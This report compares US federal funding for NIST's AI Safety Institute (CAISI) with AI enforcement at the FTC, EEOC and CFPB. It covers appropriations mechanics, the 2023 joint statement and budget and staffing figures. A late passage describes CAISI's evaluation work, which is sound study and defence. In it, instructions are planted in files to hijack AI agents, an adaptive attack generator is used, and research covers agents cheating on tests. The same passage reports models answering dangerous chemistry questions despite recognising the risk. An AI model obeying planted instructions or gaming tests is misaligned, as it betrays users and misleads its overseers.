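# Funding for the US AI Safety Institute compared with AI enforcement at the FTC, EEOC and CFPB

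## The agencies and how Congress divides the money

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses a unit that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, and in 2024 Congress gave NIST up to $10 million to set it up. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforce older laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer finance, which can also apply to companies that use AI. Some people believe that federal work on catastrophic risk, the possibility that very capable AI systems cause harm on a huge scale, takes away from enforcement against harms already occurring, such as a hiring tool that screens out older applicants.

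Attention and political priority are hard to measure, but anyone can trace the money, because Congress publishes what it gives each agency and the agencies publish how they plan to spend it. The claim can hold in the budget only if the testing unit and the enforcement agencies draw on a shared pool, meaning a fund or a spending ceiling in which more for one leaves less for the other. Whether they do depends on how each body gets its money.

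### The four bodies

NIST is a bureau of the Commerce Department. It promotes innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Its standards are voluntary, and it cannot fine companies or take them to court. NIST's unit for testing AI models was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It can measure what a model does and report the results.

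The FTC is a law enforcement agency that dates from 1914. It enforces the antitrust laws and, since Congress amended its founding statute in 1938, a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It has duties under more than 80 laws, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. One of them, the Take It Down Act, covers websites that fail to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes. About half of the agency's budget goes to consumer protection. The rest pays for competition work such as reviewing mergers, so the FTC's total budget overstates what it could spend on deceptive or unfair uses of AI.

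The EEOC enforces federal laws that protect employees and job applicants from discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability, genetic information, or age (for people 40 and older). An employer that uses software to sort applications is still making employment decisions, so its use of the software falls under the EEOC's authority.

Congress created the CFPB in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, after the financial crisis, to regulate consumer financial products such as mortgages and credit cards. It is formally a bureau of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but the Federal Reserve does not control it, and the two share little beyond an inspector general.

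The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division also enforces anti-discrimination law. Its money arrives as part of the Justice Department's budget.

### From the president's request to an agency's spending plan

Under the Constitution, no money leaves the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes an appropriation as a provision that gives an agency budget authority, which is permission to make commitments that the Treasury must pay. These commitments, such as contracts and salaries, are called obligations. The payments are called outlays and can come in a later year. Some appropriations expire at the end of the fiscal year (FY), which runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends. Others last for several years or until the agency has spent them, so the amount Congress provides for a year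 can differ from the amount an agency spends that year.

An authorization, by contrast, sets up an agency or program or defines what the agency may do. It may also name a sum that Congress can appropriate later, but it supplies no money itself, and Congress does not have to appropriate any. House and Senate rules presume that a program has an authorization before it receives funds, but these are the chambers' own rules, and an agency can still spend money that Congress appropriates for an unauthorized program.

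The yearly cycle starts with the president's budget request, which is due on the first Monday in February and is often late. Each agency then sends the appropriations committees a detailed justification. The FTC's for FY2027 is dated April 3, 2026, and addressed to the chairmen of the two subcommittees that write its bill. The request does not bind Congress, and the enacted amount can differ greatly from it. For FY2026 the president proposed $31.5 billion for the bill that includes the FTC, and Congress enacted $50.1 billion. Most of the difference came from a proposed $16.5 billion cut to earlier funding for the Internal Revenue Service that Congress did not make, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Services and General Government (FSGG) FY2026 Appropriations* (2026).

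Congress next sets an overall limit. In principle, the two chambers agree on a budget resolution, which gives each chamber's appropriations committee a total for the year. The resolution is not a law and does not go to the president. When the House and Senate do not agree on one, they often set substitute limits separately, and there may be no enforceable total until they do.

The appropriations committee in each chamber then divides its total among twelve subcommittees, each of which writes one annual spending bill. Each subcommittee's share, called its allocation, is the ceiling for its bill. On April 22, 2026, the House committee voted 32 to 28 to approve interim allocations for six of the FY2027 bills. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves Numerous FY27 Subcommittee Allocations* (2026) lists $77.341 billion for Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) and $25.298 billion for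 Financial Services and General Government (FSGG).

Much of the competition for federal money is between agencies that share a bill and its ceiling. NIST and the EEOC are both in the CJS bill, alongside the FBI, the federal prisons, NASA and the National Science Foundation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes balancing law enforcement, national security, economic development, research and space exploration with limited resources. The FTC is in the FSGG bill, with the Treasury Department and the federal courts. Agencies in different bills compete less directly and earlier, when the full committee decides how large each ceiling will be. The committee may revise the ceilings during the year, and enforcing one requires a member to object on the floor that a bill breaks it.

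Each subcommittee drafts its bill and debates amendments. The full committee then does the same and sends the bill to the floor. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign it. Senate passage often requires 60 votes to end debate, which gives the minority party a say in the final figures.

The two committees negotiate an explanatory statement alongside the final text. It details how Congress wants an agency to use its money, and a sum for one small unit inside a large agency may appear in the statement but not in the law. The statement does not bind the agency unless the law incorporates it by reference. Saturno and Lynch note that agencies tend to heed it anyway, because it shows what the people who write next year's bill intended. Once the bill is law, the agency draws up a spending plan that divides the money among its programs and offices, within any limits in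 the law and the statement.

The budget process can run months behind schedule, as it did with the FSGG bill for FY2026. The president sent his request on May 2, 2025, three months late. The House subcommittee took up its bill in July and the full committee reported it on September 5, but the fiscal year began on October 1 with nothing enacted. A temporary law restored funding on November 12. The Senate's version appeared in late November, and no committee voted on it. Negotiators from both chambers settled a joint text in January, and the president signed it on February 3, 2026, four months into the fiscal year.

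### Continuing resolutions and lapses

Congress has enacted all its regular appropriations bills on time in only four years since FY1977, most recently FY1997. When bills are late, it passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running, usually at the previous year's rate.

A continuing resolution holds an agency at its previous funding level, whatever the president has requested. The FTC asked for $426.7 million for FY2027, but its temporary funding is based on the $383.6 million that Congress enacted for FY2026. A continuing resolution also typically prohibits new work. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* describes the usual rule as a ban on activities that had no funding in the previous fiscal year. The ban can matter more than the funding level for a unit that Congress has just decided to create, since the unit may have to wait for a full-year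 bill. Congress can write exceptions, known as anomalies, for particular programs. The November 2025 resolution included one that added $28 million for security at the Supreme Court.

If a continuing resolution expires with nothing to replace it, funding lapses. The Antideficiency Act then generally forbids the affected agencies to spend, and they must stop most operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* counts three lapses in FY2026. The first affected the entire regular appropriations process and lasted 42 full days from October 1, 2025. The second lasted three days from January 31, 2026, and affected only six of the twelve bills. The FTC's appropriation lapsed because the FSGG bill was one of the six. NIST and the EEOC already had money for the rest of the year, since the president had signed the CJS bill on January 23. The third lapse affected only the Department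 of Homeland Security.

FY2027 is following the same course. On September 2, 2026, Congress enacted a continuing resolution that funds agencies at FY2026 levels through December 11 (Peter G. Peterson Foundation, *What Is a Continuing Resolution*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its twelve bills, including the FSGG bill, on November 16. Trapnell (2026) reported on November 30 that neither chamber had finished its work on the bills and that the most likely outcome was another temporary extension into February or March (*December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). FY2026 is therefore the latest year with final appropriations, and figures for FY2027 are requests and drafts.

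### How to read the figures

Most paragraphs in an appropriations act correspond to an account, which is a pot of money for a broad purpose, usually provided as a single lump sum. NIST has three accounts: one for scientific and technical work, one for industrial technology programs and one for building research facilities. The FTC has one, for salaries and expenses. A lump sum gives an agency some choice in how to spend the money, but it doesn't show how much goes to each activity. The FTC's own breakdown of its consumer protection budget has lines for subjects such as privacy, advertising and marketing, but none for AI. Working out what an enforcement agency spends on AI therefore requires looking at its cases, staff and offices.

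Congress can restrict how an agency spends part of a lump sum. "Up to" or "not to exceed" sets a maximum, and an agency that spends nothing on the item has still complied. Congress used "up to" for the AI Safety Institute's money. "No less than" or "not less than" sets a minimum that the agency must spend. The FTC's proposed wording for FY2027 allows not more than $2,000 for official receptions and requires not less than $2.7 million for its inspector general. Earmarking part of an account with such phrases divides its lump sum without adding to it.

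Some agencies charge fees and may keep them. These fees, called offsetting collections, reduce what the agency needs from the Treasury's General Fund, which holds general tax revenue. The Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, distinguishes them in its *Budget Glossary* (2005) from offsetting receipts, which an agency cannot spend without a further appropriation. The FTC collects fees from companies that notify it of mergers and from telemarketers who use the Do Not Call registry. Its appropriation names a total, and the General Fund's share falls as the fees come in. Bill totals use the amount net of fees, which makes tables easy to misread. For FY2026, the Congressional Research Service lists the FTC at its net amount of $58.6 million, although the agency's funding for the year is $383.6 million.

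The CFPB gets its money outside appropriations. Its director determines how much is "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's work, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount, up to a cap in the statute. The CFPB requests the money by letter, and its letter for the last quarter of FY2026 states a sum and names the fund at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that is to receive it (CFPB, 2026). By law, the appropriations committees do not review these transfers (Congressional Research Service, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget*, 2026), and a lapse in appropriations does not in itself interrupt them. Congress can still change the cap through ordinary legislation, as it did in 2025.

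According to the same report, a dollar for the CFPB has the same effect on the federal budget as an appropriated dollar, because the Federal Reserve normally sends its net income to the General Fund, which also supplies most appropriations. However, Congress gives up yearly control over the amount. Since FY2023 the Federal Reserve has run at a loss and has sent no excess income to the General Fund.

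Agencies report staff numbers in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two people working half time count as one FTE, as do two full-time employees who leave at the end of March, halfway through the fiscal year. Because FTE is an average over the year, an agency that loses many people in the spring will report more FTE for that year than it has employees in September.

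The table shows the route for each of the four bodies and which agencies share its ceiling.

| Body | Funding route | Others under the same ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, including CAISI | Appropriation in the CJS bill | EEOC, Justice Department, NASA, National Science Foundation and others |
| EEOC | Appropriation in the CJS bill | NIST, Justice Department, NASA, National Science Foundation and others |
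| FTC | Appropriation in the FSGG bill, reduced by fees | Treasury Department, federal courts and others |
| CFPB | Transfer from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap in law | None, because no subcommittee ceiling applies |

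## The 2023 joint statement that AI has no exemption from existing law

On April 25, 2023, FTC Chair Lina Khan, EEOC Chair Charlotte Burrows, CFPB Director Rohit Chopra and Assistant Attorney General Kristen Clarke, who headed the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, issued a three-page joint statement on how the laws their agencies already enforced apply to AI.

*Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, by Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, says that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices." The better-known wording is Khan's, from the press release the FTC issued with the statement: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

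The officials defined automated systems broadly, as "software and algorithmic processes, including AI," that people use to automate workflows, complete tasks or make decisions. The definition covers both a large language model and a simple formula that scores loan applicants. A company therefore could not avoid the agencies' claim by arguing that its product was not AI.

The statement lists three kinds of problems that can lead to unlawful discrimination:

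- **Data.** A dataset may be unrepresentative, contain errors or reflect past bias. A system can also find patterns that track a protected trait, as when a postal code stands in for race.
- **Opacity.** Many systems are "black boxes" whose workings are unclear to most people and sometimes to the developer, so it is hard for anyone to know whether they are fair.
- **Design and use.** Developers do not always understand where their customers will use a system. They may also make wrong assumptions about its users or about the procedure it replaces.

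All three can produce discrimination that nobody intended, which affects what an agency has to prove.

### The authority each agency claimed

The FTC relied on the FTC Act's bans on unfair or deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition. It had already warned companies that they might break the law by using automated tools with discriminatory impacts, making claims about AI they could not support, or deploying AI before assessing and reducing its risks. It had also made some companies destroy algorithms trained on improperly collected data.

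The EEOC cited the employment discrimination laws, which bind employers, unions and employment agencies. It had published a document on how one of these laws, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), applies to hiring software.

The CFPB claimed authority under consumer finance law, which covers discrimination in lending as well as unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. It held that a lender cannot defend a violation by saying its technology is too complex or too new to explain. The CFPB added in its own press release that the law could apply to digital marketers whose algorithms choose which consumers see a financial product.

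The Civil Rights Division enforces the Constitution and federal civil rights statutes in education, criminal justice, employment, housing, lending and voting. It pointed to a brief it had recently filed in a private lawsuit, in which it argued that the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant-screening software.

The day after the joint statement, the law firm Kelley Drye wrote that the agencies had already committed to monitoring AI and that the statement summarized their existing authority and earlier work (Kelley Drye's *FTC, CFPB, DOJ, and EEOC Pledge Increased Focus on Discrimination in AI*). The firm did see a more methodical and coordinated effort than before.

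### What an agency would have to prove

Suppose an employer's software scores job applicants and rejects everyone below a cutoff. The EEOC can investigate and, if the employer is private, sue. If the employer is a state or local government, the Justice Department would have to bring any lawsuit. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin, offers two main ways to prove a case.

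Disparate treatment means intentional discrimination. The EEOC must show that the employer treated applicants differently because of a protected trait, for example by setting the software to reject women. Clear evidence of this may not exist if the software learned its pattern from old hiring records.

The other is disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking tool disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the employer intended. The case has three steps:

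1. The agency shows that the tool causes a disparity. Guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the software passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the women's rate is three-fifths of the men's and falls below that line.
2. The employer can answer that the tool is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. It might show that high scorers do perform better at the work.
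3. Even then, the agency can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that discriminates less.

The EEOC does not have to explain how the model reached each score, but it needs the applicant data and people who can analyze it. The agency has since eliminated the jobs of many of its in-house statisticians and labor economists, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

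Under the ADA, a tool can be unlawful because it screens out one applicant with a disability who could do the job, so a case does not need group statistics.

If a lender's software rejects a loan application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to tell the applicant why. The 2024 version of the joint statement, posted by the EEOC as *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), describes the CFPB's view that the reasons must be accurate and specific. To win a case on this point, the CFPB must prove that the explanation was inadequate, but it does not have to prove discrimination.

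It has become harder for the CFPB to show that the rejection itself was discriminatory. Regulation B, which implements the credit act, used to recognize disparate impact under the name "effects test." On April 22, 2026, the bureau published a final rule that eliminates the test from July 21, 2026 (Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026)). Before that date, it had already stopped using disparate impact in fair lending work and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender that deliberately uses a postal code as a substitute for race can still face a case. But under its current reading of the law, the bureau has no discrimination claim if the software learned the same pattern from past loans without anyone intending it.

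Disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still protects some borrowers (Mondaq, 2026), and the Justice Department can in principle use the housing act against a mortgage lender. A court may also strike down the new rule. Two fair housing and community groups and two companies sued on May 27, 2026, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority (Consumer Finance Monitor).

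The FTC could also pursue either case by examining what the software's seller promised. If a vendor told customers that its tool was free of bias, the FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their decisions. To prove unfairness instead, it would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. Neither test requires intent. The FTC Act does not cover banks, but the agency can use it against many other lenders.

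### No new powers or money

The statement ends with a note that it is for information only, has no immediate legal effect, creates no rights or obligations and "is not enforceable." It set up no office, created no jobs and provided no money.

The officials pledged to use their powers "vigorously" but did not commit to any number of AI cases. Each agency had to pay for any investigation out of its existing budget and assign staff who could have worked on something else. The CFPB's press release did mention some concrete work, including a forthcoming paper on chatbots in banking and a channel for engineers and data scientists to report misconduct. The bureau's own experts were to review the reports.

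The joint statement came with no funding of its own, unlike the AI Safety Institute, which received $10 million from Congress the following year. Comparing that $10 million with zero would be misleading, however, because the enforcement agencies already had lawyers, investigators and legal powers that they could use on AI without a new appropriation.

### The 2024 version

In April 2024, the Justice Department announced that six more federal bodies had joined an updated version of the statement, raising the number of signatories from four to ten. Five were cabinet departments: Education, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, and Labor. The sixth was the Consumer Protection Branch of the Justice Department's Civil Division, whose work includes combating AI-enabled scams.

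The new version kept the definition of automated systems, the pledge and the note on legal effect. Most of the changes were in the examples. The FTC's entry replaced its earlier warnings to companies with a ban it had imposed on one company's use of facial recognition. The EEOC added a document on disparate impact under Title VII. The Labor Department's entry described a new requirement that federal contractors provide records that help the department find discrimination by AI in hiring. The Department of Labor (2024) emphasized the responsibilities of employers that use these systems in its announcement.

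The larger group covered more areas of law, such as discrimination in schools and health care. The new members, like the original ones, joined with their existing budgets, so the expansion added no funding.

### What became of the statement after January 2025

All four original signatories had left their posts by early February 2025. President Trump fired Burrows before her term expired, which TechTarget's *Trump actions could undermine EEOC AI bias efforts* called unprecedented. He had also revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which directed agencies to use their authority against AI-related discrimination.

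The statement remained on some government websites. The FTC's press release appears to have still been online in June 2026, and the CFPB's in February 2026. The Justice Department's announcement of the 2024 version is available with a banner marking it as archived. National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC's AI page, which had linked to the joint statements, was gone as of March 21, 2026. The statement may have survived at its own address on the EEOC's site.

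The agencies also removed related material. The EEOC took down its guidance on AI in hiring, and the FTC deleted blog posts from Lina Khan's tenure, including one on AI and consumer harm (Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*).

None of the four agencies is known to have formally withdrawn the joint statement. The closest any came was in May 2025, when the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. The joint statement is not among the eight policy statements on that list, but it could be among the 39 documents in the miscellaneous category. The CFPB did withdraw its April 2023 policy statement on abusive practices (PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*). Its press release on the joint statement had cited that policy statement as covering abusive uses of AI. The withdrawal notice did not dispute the legal analysis in any of the 67 documents,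 according to the National Consumer Law Center's page *Consumer Financial Protection Act*.

A formal withdrawal would have changed little because the statement had no legal force. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, made the same point about the EEOC's guidance, telling TechTarget that it was an attempt to help employers understand how existing law would apply to AI. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), from the law firm Cooley, likewise told employers that Title VII, the ADA and the age discrimination law still cover their AI tools.

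AI still has no exemption from existing law, but this means only that the same rules apply to AI as to everything else. When an agency narrows a general rule, as the CFPB did with Regulation B, it also narrows the protection against AI. An agency can also leave a law unenforced. The EEOC has stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases, but workers and applicants can still bring their own in federal court (Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability*).

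One private lawsuit is testing how far existing law reaches. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and says the software screened him out because of his race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, so Mobley argues that it acted as the employers' agent. The EEOC supported his legal theories in a brief in April 2024. That July the court refused to dismiss the case, and in May 2025 it provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and older nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether Workday discriminated.

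The FTC's current leadership also relies on the premise that existing law covers AI, though for different ends. In July 2026 the agency voted 2–0 to publish a proposed policy statement for comment. Under the statement, AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes (FTC (2026)). The reasoning is that companies have marketed their systems as giving the best answer they can, so secretly steering a system away from a correct answer may mislead users (Frankfurt Kurnit (2026)). The proposal criticizes Colorado's AI law, which aims to prevent algorithmic discrimination, for appearing to force companies to alter their models' outputs. In 2023 the FTC had warned companies that using tools with discriminatory impacts might violate the FTC Act, the same law the proposal relies on.

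## The AI Safety Institute's appropriations, 2023 to 2026

The enforcement agencies could apply old laws to AI with the staff they already had, but the AI Safety Institute was new, and NIST had to pay for its work from its existing budget until Congress funded it. Congress has since allowed the institute up to $10 million a year, and a separate government technology fund provided a one-time $10 million. The table lists the annual sums.

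| Fiscal year | Request | Result for the institute or CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million, from four senators | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for all of NIST's AI work, from the president | $10 million, under a full-year continuing resolution |
| 2026 | A cut to NIST's research account, from the president | Up to $10 million, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work |
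| 2027 | $27 million, from the president | No final appropriation by early December 2026 |

### The first $10 million

The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, a month into FY2024. Congress had not yet passed that year's spending bills, so NIST was running on a continuing resolution.

On January 5, 2024, Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Maria Cantwell, two Republicans and two Democrats, wrote to the leaders of the Senate's CJS subcommittee to ask for $10 million to establish the institute (Office of Senator Young, 2024). They understood that NIST would hire experts in measuring what AI models can do and in red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The money would also support a joint research center and a consortium of companies and other organizations.

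Congress agreed to the funding in March 2024. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* gives the amount as "up to $10 million" and calls it a down payment. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the four senators welcomed "$10 million in initial funding." Many later accounts also omit "up to," although it means that Congress set a maximum rather than a fixed amount.

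### Why "up to" need not add money

NIST's laboratories get their money from one large account, Scientific and Technical Research and Services. The AI Safety Institute has no account of its own. Its $10 million comes from the laboratories' account, under an instruction about how NIST may use the money in the explanatory statement that accompanies the law.

NIST's research account held $843.9 million in FY2026, excluding projects that members of Congress picked for particular recipients, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Any money NIST spent on its AI testing unit, up to a ceiling of $10 million, came out of that total, leaving at least $833.9 million for everything else its laboratories do. Congress can raise the account by $10 million when it adds a line like the unit's, but it doesn't have to. In FY2026 the laboratories' money fell by $13.3 million from the year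 before, while the unit's ceiling stayed the same. The institute's first $10 million likewise came in a year when Congress cut NIST's budget overall.

It is less clear how firmly the ceiling binds NIST. Section 4 of the FY2024 act gives the explanatory statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a conference committee's statement, according to the Congressional Record (2024). The FY2026 act has a similar section (Congressional Record (2026)). These sections do not make the $10 million a statutory limit, but Congress added other controls for FY2026. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that agencies in the CJS bill must follow the statement's directions, submit spending plans within 45 days and meet the committees' requirements before moving money between activities.

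NIST's yearly spending on the testing unit is also hard to determine, because its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* combines the unit with the rest of NIST's AI research in one budget line. In FY2025 NIST had $51.0 million for that line and committed $38.2 million of it. For FY2026 it received $56.0 million and expected to commit $70.0 million by using money left over from earlier years.

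### The Technology Modernization Fund

The other $10 million came from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), which Congress created through the Modernizing Government Technology Act of 2017. Federal agencies can apply to the fund for money to replace old computer systems or build new ones. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's property and purchasing, manages the fund, and a board of federal technology officials chooses the projects. Most of the money Congress has put into the fund, $1 billion, came from the American Rescue Plan Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2021.

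The fund made its award to NIST in 2024. The stated purpose was to build evaluation tools, test models and safeguards, and develop good practices so that federal agencies could adopt AI safely. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants Congress to give the unit more money, points out that this purpose is narrower than the unit's current job.

IFP calls the award a loan but does not give its repayment terms. By law, an agency that takes money from the fund must sign an agreement to repay it, but after the 2021 law, the fund's managers let some projects repay only part of what they received. NIST's later budgets will have to cover any part of the $10 million it must repay, so only the rest is extra money.

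The timing of the award is also uncertain. IFP spreads it over FY2025 and FY2026 and adds half to the $10 million appropriation to get a current budget of about $15 million. NIST's accounts show $4.3 million from the GSA for "IT modernization" in FY2025 and no GSA transfer for FY2026. NIST does not label the $4.3 million as TMF money, although the source and description fit. The rest of the award may have arrived in FY2024 or may not have passed through this part of the accounts. The $15 million is therefore an estimate, and a third of it comes from a one-time award.

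### FY2025 and the change of name

For FY2025, President Biden requested an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing at NIST. The money would have had several uses, including funding the institute.

In a letter published by the Federation of American Scientists, more than 80 organizations urged the Senate to provide the full amount (FAS 2024). The signers included OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, groups that work on catastrophic risk, such as the Center for AI Safety, and also the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology. These last three might be expected to object if they thought money for testing came at the expense of civil rights or consumer protection, though signing didn't require them to choose between the two. Workday, whose hiring software is the subject of the Mobley lawsuit, also signed.

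The institute did not get the increase and received $10 million again in FY2025. The House Appropriations Committee proposed a bill that would have raised NIST's research account but cut the agency's total funding by $45 million from its FY2024 level. No regular CJS bill became law for FY2025. In March 2025, Congress instead passed a full-year continuing resolution, which held most accounts in the CJS bill at the FY2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

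In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and shifted its focus toward national security and foreign AI. Congress had already set the budget for that year, and the change brought no new money.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended more work for CAISI but supplied no money for it. The plan recommended over 90 federal actions and named NIST in more than 25 of them, according to NIST (2026). Several were for CAISI, including building tests for national security risks and studying whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. As IFP notes, the plan does not legally bind agencies.

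### FY2026: $10 million of the $55 million

President Trump's FY2026 budget proposed cutting NIST's research account. Congress rejected the cut when it passed the CJS bill as part of a three-bill package (Legilist's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development* (2026)).

The explanatory statement directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement science, of which "up to" $10 million is for expanding the work through CAISI. Some websites mistakenly give CAISI's budget as the full $55 million. Most of NIST's AI work happens outside CAISI. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, for instance, runs evaluations of generative AI and a program on detecting deepfakes.

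The minimum keeps NIST from using the $55 million for research outside AI, but NIST could in principle spend the whole sum on AI programs other than CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI has still received $10 million for each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. Inflation has since reduced what that amount can buy.

### The request for FY2027

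The president's request for FY2027 is the first to propose a large increase for CAISI. It adds $16 million to a base that NIST puts at $11 million, for a total of $27 million. NIST's budget slides from June 2026 list $28 million, apparently because they include in CAISI's total an inflation adjustment of about $0.9 million for all of NIST's AI work.

NIST would use $11 million of the increase to rapidly test American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models, to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values."

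The increase would create 34 jobs. NIST assumes they will take time to fill, so it budgets for 25 full-time equivalents in the first year. Most are for scientists and engineers, at salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000, and two are for specialists in offensive cyber operations. Pay and benefits account for about $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. Most of the rest goes to research contracts, other services, equipment and utilities.

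With the extra money in the request, NIST would aim to publish eight reports on rapid tests of advanced models in 2027, rising to 12 a year from 2029. Without it, the targets are four in 2027 and five a year from 2029.

In the same request, the administration proposed expanding CAISI while shrinking NIST, the agency that houses it. Only two of NIST's budget programs would avoid a cut, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Quantum science would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19.4 million compared with FY2026.

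### Staff and output

NIST reports staff, like spending, for all its AI work together. It had 67 full-time-equivalent staff working on AI in FY2025 and expected 82 in FY2026, and the request would raise this to 111 in FY2027. These figures include CAISI's staff, but the budget does not list them separately.

NIST's March 2026 presentation to its outside advisers gives a picture of what CAISI does with its people and money. Its evaluations fall into a few groups:

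- **General capabilities.** Automated tests measure how well models handle software engineering, reasoning and mathematics.
- **National security.** CAISI tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons.
- **Chinese models.** It has published two pieces of work on the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. One covers their tendency to advance Communist Party narratives.
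- **Agents.** These are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and CAISI measures how easily an attacker can take control of them.

The work on agents began before the AI Safety Institute became CAISI. Staff built an imitation office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files. They planted instructions to see whether an agent would follow an attacker's orders over its user's. The institute published its first results in January 2025 and released the improved testing code. CAISI later built a system that generates attacks, keeps the ones that work best and modifies them. A model can do well against a fixed list of attacks and still fail against someone who keeps adapting. NIST reports that the system found strong attacks against leading models and that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones.

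CAISI's agreements with AI developers may let it do more than its budget alone would allow. As of March 2026, it had three memoranda of understanding with leading AI companies. Under such agreements, CAISI can get access to models before and after release, share results in confidence and try to break a model's safeguards without violating the company's terms of service. Even a research group with far more money would need the companies' permission to do this. However, the companies grant access voluntarily, and the agreements do not give CAISI the power to stop a release.

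CAISI also has research agreements with outside groups such as RAND, a policy research organization, and METR, which evaluates AI systems. More than 290 organizations belong to its consortium. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and facilities but cannot pay its partner. CAISI can therefore benefit from work whose cost does not appear in its budget.

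One such agreement, with the data and testing company Scale AI, dates from February 2025 and produced its first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or dangerous purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models often recognized that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose chemistry, and Scale supplied much of the expertise in building tests.

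CAISI also leads a task force through which other federal agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, contribute to its tests. It has issued draft guidance on running automated evaluations and published research on how AI agents cheat on tests.

### Estimates of what CAISI needs

IFP (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of what CAISI's assignments would cost. A limited version of the center would need $26 million a year by its estimate, and one able to carry out all of its assignments under the AI Action Plan would need $84 million.

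It sorted the tasks in the plan and in Lutnick's announcement into four areas of work and estimated how many people each area would need. These estimates draw on conversations with members of leading evaluation organizations and on staffing at comparable bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It assumed a salary of $195,200 for every employee and multiplied it by 1.8, a ratio taken from NIST's budget, to cover benefits and other costs, for a total of about $350,000 per person.

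In the full version, building evaluations and standards is the largest of the four areas, at $24.6 million. Running evaluations and monitoring the field costs $13.7 million, communication and work with industry $10.2 million, and bringing expertise into government $3.5 million. The four areas total $52 million, and the remaining $32 million covers managers and support staff, overhead, contracts and computing. IFP sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overhead, and contracts and grants at 10%. These percentages imply that the full version would employ about 185 people and the limited version fewer than 60.

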